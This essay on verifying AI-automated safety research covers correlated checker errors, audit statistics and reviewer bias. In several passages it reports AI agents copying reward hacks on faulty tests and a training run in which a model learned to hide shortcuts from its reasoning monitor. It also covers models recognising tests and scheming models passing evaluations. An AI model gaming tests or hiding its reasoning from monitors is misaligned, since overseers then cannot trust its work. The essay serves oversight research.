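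One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If n verdicts have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied a single checker marking eight attempts by a small model at the same mathematics problem. The checker's errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.53, so the eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent verdicts. The correlation was close to zero for simple formatting, such as degree signs, and high for answers that the checker had to parse, such as fractions and square roots. In the example, the invented checkers have a ρ of 0.57, so five of them are worth 1.5 independent checkers. Han cites a 2026 result by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families were worth about two independent votes.

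*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different errors when checking agents' work against a list of requirements, with an average overlap of 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. Each model also had its own pattern of errors. GPT-5.4, for instance, was strict on coding and often treated optional conditions as compulsory.

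A low overlap does not prove independence, however, because overlap also depends on how often the models err. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors that either model makes, two independent checkers that each err on 30% of items would overlap by 18%. Two that each err on 10% would overlap by only 5%, so an overlap of 16% between them would indicate substantial correlation. The useful number for a developer is how many of the wrong results that pass one checker also pass the other.

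### Why pooling models still found more

Litvak's planted-error test seems to contradict all this. The best of the eleven systems missed 29 of the 100 errors, and pooling all eleven reduced that to seven.

But if the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all of them would have been 0.02 out of 100. The actual number was seven, several hundred times higher. Both findings fit a mixture of errors that some models catch and others miss, depending on their strengths, and errors that no current model notices. Using different models helps with the first kind. All seven remaining errors were deleted passages, and adding an eleventh model that reads the same edited text does little to reveal a deletion.

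The gain in this comparison came from adding models from other companies, which found many additional errors, whereas rerunning one model found none. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also found that different models flagged different problems. It ran the same reviewing software on Claude Opus 4.7, on GPT-5.5 and on a group of more efficient models with pooled comments. All three sources flagged only 32% of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. Human reviewers and the AI systems flagged mostly different paragraphs, so a person may add more to an AI panel than another model would. But a flagged paragraph does not necessarily contain a real error, and two reviewers who find different trivial faults could both miss the serious one.

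A developer can measure the correlation on its own pipeline by running two checkers on a set of results known to be wrong. If each checker passes 30 of 100 wrong results, about nine would get past both if their errors were independent. A count of 21 would give the correlation of 0.57 from the example, with a margin of error of about eight on the count. Han stresses that the wrong results should be the generator's own mistakes, because a checker can be excellent at spotting random errors and poor at spotting the ones its generator tends to make. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* adds that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass a fixed check more often, so the measurement is out of date once the generator changes.

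### Agents that leave the checking to others

Checkers' errors can also become correlated for social reasons if the checkers can see each other's work or know that others are checking.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the main task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between the two. In the teams, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

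The teams' software missed many more patients than the single agents' software. The share of sepsis cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7. With two less capable models, the gaps were only one and five points. But a more capable model did not always have a bigger gap. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

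To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Each coder had a module to finish, and no one was responsible for the safety of the whole system. Across models, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the explanation was much weaker for the recommender, where only Opus 4.7 showed a consistent link.

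Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also tried all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. They got the best results by making one agent responsible for safety from start to finish, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

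These agents were all Claude models with conflicting goals, and they were building software, so the size of the effect may not carry over to research review. But a pipeline that gives one checker the statistics, another the code and a third the citations has the same structure. Each could do its part well while none checks whether the experiment supports the claim. At least one checker should have to assess this for the result as a whole, without being told that others will look too.

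### Cheating that spreads between generators

Contact between generators creates a different problem, because it can lead them to make the same error instead of separate ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, but an honest agent could report the fault or submit code that failed it.

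Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and nothing was marked as accepted. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

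A good checker did not fully stop agents from copying cheats. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a mistaken acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. The record showed agents a method that worked, as well as indicating what was permitted.

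Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record, but this difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Warnings from honest agents also greatly reduced cheating if they came before any cheat was accepted. After one unmarked cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and two after a second.

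A checker's results are much less predictable when the generator repeats the same error. If a generator's 40 wrong candidates contain unrelated errors and the checker's miss rate is 30%, the checker will pass about 12 of them, and rarely more than 18. If all 40 use the same trick, there could be a 30% chance that it passes all of them and a 70% chance that it passes none. The average is still 12, so this risk can't be detected from a miss rate measured on varied errors.

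Nobody has reported whether the scoring tricks in Anthropic's April study spread through its nine agents' shared forum. A developer can keep the benefits of sharing while limiting the spread of such tricks by posting results only after they pass a check, hiding rejected methods from other agents, and starting new problems with fresh agents.

### Why AI research may hide its errors better

Developers base a decision to deploy a model on many results. Bowkis and colleagues call the combined judgement an overall safety assessment. They define it as an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that even if the AI agents doing the research are not scheming, their mistakes could still lead them to produce a convincing safety assessment for a dangerous system.

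Human research contains undetected errors too, and most sciences correct them over time as later experiments fail or products break. In alignment, the event that reveals the error may be the deployment of a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors to be harder to spot when AI does the research:

1. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others.
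2. Agents make mistakes that people would not. A test may, for example, contain subtle signs of which model wrote it, and the model under test may pick up on them.
3. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods produce research with more errors in common.
4. A larger volume of research has more complicated connections between its parts, and reviewers have less time for each piece.
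5. Methods for aligning systems far more capable than people may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

The evidence for these claims varies. In the debate experiments, a generator trained without a critic learned to fool an AI judge, which shows the effect of optimisation pressure. Kim and Goel's results support the claim about shared errors. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, reviewers examined less as volume grew. The claim about strange mistakes rests mainly on examples, and the last claim concerns systems that do not yet exist. No study seems to have measured whether experts miss more errors in alignment research produced by AI than in comparable human work.

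Errors could also spread through the measures that agents use. If agents start to invent their own measures, a hidden flaw in one will affect every later result that uses it, including results that other agents obtain independently.

### Ten sound papers and one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten assume the "persona selection model", roughly the theory that a model behaves like one of the characters it learned to imitate in training. If that theory is wrong, none of the ten papers is good evidence.

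Suppose, for example, that the developer starts with a 20% probability that the model is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, and the probability that the model is scheming falls to 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is then:

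0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 = 0.101

The probability of scheming is now 2.5%, about a hundred times higher. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would lower it only to 2.4%. The calculation has the same form as the one for checkers, with the case where the assumption is false in place of the hard errors.

Correlated errors come from the agents, from biases that human reviewers share, and from the research methods. Some correlations are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others are harder to find, because the errors in three papers can be dependent even when the errors in any two of them are independent. The pattern of correlations can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would be wrong at the same time.

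Selecting a few key papers would simplify the combination, but the developer would have to trust whoever chose them. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods such as debate do not solve the problem either, because they were designed for claims that follow logically from smaller claims, not for uncertain evidence with overlapping causes.

### Replies to the argument

Discounting AI research because it is unreliable works only if a developer limits how much all the papers together can change its mind. Cautious experts may well discount it already, and a developer might treat a million AI-written papers as it would a few thousand human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort, with little false confidence. But if the developer in the example halves the weight of each of the ten papers, its estimate is 0.8%, still three times too low. With a hundred papers, the same discount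 makes it nearly certain that the model is safe. To set a limit on the papers' combined influence, the developer needs some idea of what they have in common.

Another reply comes from engineers who test complex machines such as self-driving cars. They list the situations that matter, measure how many the tests have covered, and add new ones as they find gaps. Applied to AI, this method would make part of a vague judgement about safety measurable and reduce the range of tasks on which human judgement is unreliable. It would not help with a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test, which is the case where a shared assumption does the most damage.

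Human scientists also share assumptions, and whole fields have sometimes been wrong for decades. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge this, citing nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travels through an invisible "aether". They claim that AI will make the problem worse, and it might, given that 98% of the sycophancy methods in Chen and colleagues' study used the same basic technique. But AI research is much easier to diversify. A developer can't easily ask a hundred human experts to set aside their training and start from a different theory, but can give agents different starting assumptions in an afternoon. The April study got better results by doing this on a small scale.

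In the ten-paper example, if a developer commissions one study that tests the shared assumption directly, and this cuts the chance that the assumption is wrong from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming falls from 2.5% to 0.3%. Another hundred papers of the original kind would reduce it far less. Agents could do much of the work, including searching the papers for shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise in which one group hides errors in a body of research and another tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people can check closely. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone.

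## What each layer asks people to trust, and how human audits test it

A developer that lets AI checkers accept results no person has examined relies on assumptions about those checkers. It can test most of these assumptions on results it already knows to be right or wrong. The hours below are based on the earlier estimates of four hours for a full expert check, half an hour to plant an error, and 15 minutes to read a debate or a judge's explanation.

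| Layer | What must be true | How to test it | If it is false | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | It rejects this generator's wrong results much more often than its sound ones | Submit 100 reports with planted errors and 100 that experts have confirmed as sound | The developer discards good research and the wrong share hardly changes | 450 |
| Critic with judge | The critic tells right from wrong better than the judge, and the judge checks the critic's claims | Compare their separate verdicts on the same 200 reports and read 50 of the judge's explanations | The judge gains nothing or repeats the critic's mistakes | 12 more |
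| Debate | False claims are harder to defend than to refute before this judge | Hold debates on 100 claims with known answers, with debaters trained to win | The more persuasive side wins, right or wrong | 25 more with a human judge |
| Replication | The second agent can rebuild sound results and does not repeat the generator's mistakes | Have it rebuild 50 sound results and 50 with errors planted in the code | Experts chase false alarms, or two systems agree on a wrong number | 25 more |
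| Mechanical check | The score or formal statement captures the claim that matters | Ask experts to find ways to pass without achieving the goal | Every result that passes may be wrong in the same way | perhaps 40 per benchmark |

Confirming the 100 sound reports takes 400 of these hours, but the developer can reuse them for the later tests.

Evidence suggests that the first assumption can fail. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-generated reviews gave papers much higher ratings than human reviewers did. The gap was widest for low-quality papers, which the AI reviews would have accepted and people would have rejected. The study found no extra leniency towards papers written with AI help. *LLM-REVal* (2025), however, reports that AI reviewers preferred AI-written papers. When people judged the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in AI scores, they chose the human-written paper 56.7%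 of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%, but 15 pairs are too few to settle the disagreement.

### Trust that passes along a chain

Testing one layer often means trusting another. Suppose a developer relies on an agent to rebuild experiments because it did well on PaperBench. PaperBench uses an AI grader, and the main reason to trust the agent's score is that the grader mostly agreed with researchers on five papers. The developer's confidence in every later replication then depends partly on those five papers.

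A lenient grader makes a checker look better than it is. If a checker misses 20% of errors and the grader wrongly gives it credit for half of those, the measured miss rate will be 10%. The grader is most likely to make this mistake when the test has no answer key and it tends to miss the same errors as the checker.

The mistake can then spread if the developer uses the certified checker to label a test set for its successor. Flawed results that the first checker missed will count as sound in the new set. A better checker that rejects them will appear to raise false alarms, and the developer may choose a worse checker instead.

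To prevent this, people should label at least part of every test set. The developer should also have experts audit a random sample of the results that the whole pipeline accepts. This audit can catch a fault in any part of the pipeline, provided the experts recognise the wrong result it produces. The developer still needs the separate tests to find out which part failed.

### How many results to audit

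Suppose experts check n randomly chosen results and find nothing wrong. If a fraction p of all accepted results were wrong, the chance of this happening would be:

chance of a clean audit = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5% and n at 59, the chance is just under 5%. A clean audit of 59 results therefore lets the developer conclude, with 95% confidence, that the wrong share is below 5%. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 299 results. If the experts find an error or two, the developer needs a larger sample to support the same conclusion:

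| Wrong share is below | Errors found | Results audited | Hours at 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 59 | 236 |
| 5% | 1 | 93 | 372 |
| 5% | 2 | 124 | 496 |
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 1,196 |
| 1% | 1 | 473 | 1,892 |

The developer has to choose the row before starting the audit. If it keeps adding results until the audit passes, the true confidence is lower than 95%. A fairly good pipeline can also fail the audit. If 1% of its accepted results are wrong, a sample of 59 will still contain at least one error 45% of the time.

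The number of results humans must audit hardly depends on how many the pipeline produces, so audit time per accepted result falls as volume grows. An audit of 1,196 hours comes to 72 minutes per result if the pipeline has 1,000 accepted results, and 86 seconds if it has 50,000. Auditing a fixed 10% of 50,000 results would take 20,000 hours and remove only a tenth of the errors. At high volume, audits are useful mainly for measuring the share of accepted results that are wrong. To reduce that share, the developer has to improve the generator or the checkers.

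A clean audit applies only to the generator and checker that produced the sample. A new generator may make more errors, or different ones that the checker is worse at catching, so the developer needs a new audit. The developer with a six-month lead and 15,600 expert hours could run 13 audits of 299 results each, one every two weeks, if its experts did nothing else.

Replacing only the checker requires less new auditing. The developer can run the new checker on the results that experts have already audited, and most of the earlier audit findings still apply. Experts then only need to audit a new sample of the results that the old checker rejected but the new one accepts.

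### Errors that the auditors also miss

An audit counts only the errors that experts recognise. If they recognise a fraction d of wrong results, the limit on the wrong share becomes:

true limit = measured limit / d

If experts catch 70% of errors, a clean audit of 299 results puts the share of accepted results that are wrong below 1.4% instead of 1%. Experts may catch far fewer of some kinds of flaw. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. If auditors did no better, a clean audit of 299 results would show only that fewer than 79% of accepted results had such a flaw. Conference reviewers are often rushed, so an expert with four hours should do better, but the developer has to measure by how much.

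One way to estimate d is to have two experts check the same results separately. If one finds ten errors, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. The experts found 14 different errors between them, which leaves about six that neither found. This method doubles the expert hours, and it underestimates the total when the same errors are hard for both experts, for the same reason that multiplying AI checkers' miss rates is too optimistic.

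If every expert shares a mistaken assumption, d is zero for the errors that follow from it, and auditing a larger sample doesn't help. For example, auditors who don't know that models can recognise tests would pass every honesty experiment with that flaw. When researchers discover a new kind of flaw, the developer should search its old results for it, and AI agents can do this cheaply.

Auditors with the 10% false-alarm rate given earlier would report about six errors in a sample of 59 that contained none, so a second expert should check each reported error.

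### Random audits, planted errors and escalation

A developer can also plant errors, or escalate disagreements, meaning that it sends an expert the results on which its checkers disagree.

| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | wrong share of accepted results | errors that experts also miss | 236 to 1,196 |
| Planted errors | miss rate on the kinds planted | kinds that nobody thought to plant | about 50 for 100 errors |
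| Escalation | no overall rate, but it finds individual errors | errors that every checker passes | up to 4 per disagreement |

Planted errors are the most efficient way to compare two prompts or models because every test item contains a known error, whereas a random audit of a good pipeline uses most of its hours on sound results. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the generator's own errors, and only a random audit measures how many of the generator's errors get past the checkers.

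Escalation works well only if the checkers seldom reject sound results. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of wrong results, with 21% getting past both, and each independently rejects 10% of sound results. They would disagree on 18% of wrong results and 18% of sound ones, so an expert who reads the disputed results would find no more errors than in a random sample of the same size from the generator's results. If each checker rejected only 2% of sound results, they would disagree on about 4% of those, and a wrong result would be more than four times as likely as a sound one to reach the expert.

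Escalation can't replace a random audit, because the error rate among disputed results doesn't tell us the rate among undisputed ones. A reasonable schedule would be to plant errors whenever the prompt changes, run a random audit whenever the generator changes, and escalate disagreements continuously. Experts should also fully check any result that a deployment decision depends on, because a random sample weights trivial and important results equally.

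### When the checker's verdict trains the generator

A developer may also use the checker's verdicts as a training signal, rewarding the generator for work that passes. Take the earlier mix of errors, with 75 easy ones, of which the checker misses 10%, and 25 hard ones, of which it misses 90%. Suppose training removes nine-tenths of the easy errors and none of the hard ones:

| | Before training | After training |
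|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 32.5 |
| Errors accepted | 30 | 23 |
| Checker's miss rate | 30% | 72% |

The generator makes two-thirds fewer errors, but the number that get accepted falls by less than a quarter. Training still helped somewhat here, though it does harm if the generator learns to hide errors that would otherwise be easy to catch.

In October 2026, Google described an example from one of its own training runs, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

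| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious terms would have shown a large improvement while cheating probably increased. A checker that caught exactly the shortcuts the model mentioned would have gone from missing 11% of shortcuts to missing 36%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number missed quadrupled.

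In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A developer can use one checker for training and another for acceptance, and never reward the generator for passing the second. But the second checker still gradually becomes less independent if the developer uses its scores to pick the best of many training runs. Likewise, if the developer trains the generator on errors that an audit found, experts need to audit a new sample to learn whether the share of wrong outputs has fallen.

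Agents may also behave differently depending on who they think is checking. *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. Auditors should therefore draw their sample after the agents have finished, and give agents no sign of which results it will include. If a generator and a checker could cooperate against the auditor, their agreement would be no evidence that a result was sound.

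### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its equations or ask who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation combines the two.

Reviewers of human research often have good evidence about how the work was done without looking for it. They may know from experience that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. A review of the output that is good enough for a colleague's paper may therefore be too weak for an AI-written paper that looks just as good.

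In Carlsmith's account, evaluating the process means understanding how an agent generalises from tasks where people can check its work to tasks where they can't. Evidence can come from the agent's behaviour across many situations and from looking inside the model. Both matter more as the output gets harder to judge directly. But a scheming model could behave well whenever it suspected a test, and one able to manipulate its own internal states might mislead researchers who inspect them.

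A developer could test generalisation by disguising crisp tasks as fuzzy ones. It would remove the score from a problem with a known answer, ask the agent for an argued conclusion, and compare that conclusion with the answer. If the agent is careful only when it expects a score, its good record on scored tasks is a poor reason to trust it on fuzzy ones. The test works only if the agent cannot tell that the problem has a known answer.

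Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research can improve both kinds of evaluation before anyone relies on AI for conceptual research. This would add more steps that people have to trust, but the first steps would be experiments they already know how to check.

The easiest process evidence to collect is the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring this reasoning, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the ability to monitor it might be fragile. There are now signs that this ability is weakening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less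 useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Researchers can also inspect a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent its internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that turns these numbers into text. The tool starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

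Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An expert reviewing the earlier honesty test would need this information. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the tool can identify an internal state without explaining it, much as a library shelf number identifies a book without describing its contents. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool's descriptions identified the right activation in all 320 comparisons. But the wrong options came from different conversations, which makes the task easier than deciding whether an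 agent was honest in a particular conversation.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested abilities closer to what an auditor needs, such as detecting when a model had silently made something up. They extended the tool to use activations from several layers and positions, and their changes improved its results and reduced its false claims. All of its scores rose early in training, but longer training sometimes made it worse at auditing. Developers therefore can't assume that a tool that rebuilds activations more accurately is also better for auditing.

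A simpler option is a probe, a small detector trained to recognise one pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect a signal accompanying cheating and can run in real time on large numbers of transcripts. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

These tools cannot catch every kind of error. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that a monitor with access to activations can beat a transcript-only monitor only on questions the transcript leaves open. Transcripts often leave open whether an agent knew it was cheating. But if an agent sincerely believes a wrong conclusion, there may be no sign of deception to detect.

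Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but according to Lindsey, the interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also shifted from trying to explain models' mechanisms completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. For now, it makes sense to have an expert check any result that an internal monitor flags, but not to audit less when it flags nothing. Developers should also avoid training the generator against these monitors, because it might learn to hide the signal.

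### Automation bias in the remaining human reviewers

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's verdict with too little scrutiny. If auditors rely on the checker's verdict, they will repeat some of its mistakes, and the audit will make the pipeline look better than it is.

The evidence from peer review is mixed. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises an analysis of reviews at the ICLR conference, at least 15.8% of which were AI-assisted. Compared with human reviews of the same papers, the AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%. The AI tools may have made reviewers more lenient, but the reviewers who chose to use them may also have already differed from the others.

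Kim and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial of two review policies at ICML 2026. One policy banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Acceptance rates differed by half a percentage point and average scores by 0.01, so help with reading and writing seems to have little effect on verdicts. The trial did not test what happens when reviewers know that an AI checker has already approved the work, as auditors usually do.

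The ban was also hard to enforce. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers subject to it said they had used a language model. Under the other policy, 36.5% reported at least one explicitly prohibited use, often because of workload or uncertainty about what was allowed.

If experts simply passed on an AI model's opinion for 22.5% of the results in a 59-result audit, only about 46 of the checks would be independent. An audit that found no errors would then show that fewer than 6.3% of results are wrong, rather than fewer than 5%. Instructions to language models, hidden in the submissions, helped ICML catch several hundred reviews that broke the rules. A developer could more easily have its auditors work on computers without access to AI models.

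Auditors should also record their own verdict before they see the checker's comments. This is not enough, because an auditor who receives only accepted results knows the checker passed all of them. Real errors may also be so rare that auditors become less attentive. If 1% of accepted results are wrong, an expert who checks ten a week will come across an error about once every ten weeks.

Adding rejected results and planted errors to the sample helps with both problems. Planting 30 errors in an audit of 299 results would add about 135 hours, or 11%, and would provide an estimate of d, the share of errors that auditors recognise. If the auditors caught 24 of the 30, they would be recognising about 80% of such errors, and the upper limit on the share of wrong results after a clean audit would be 1.25% instead of 1%.

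Auditors may also gradually get worse at recognising errors if they stop doing research and only check what agents produce. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI assistance can reduce people's opportunities to develop expertise. Repeating the planted-error test would reveal such a decline, and having auditors spend part of their time on their own research might prevent it.
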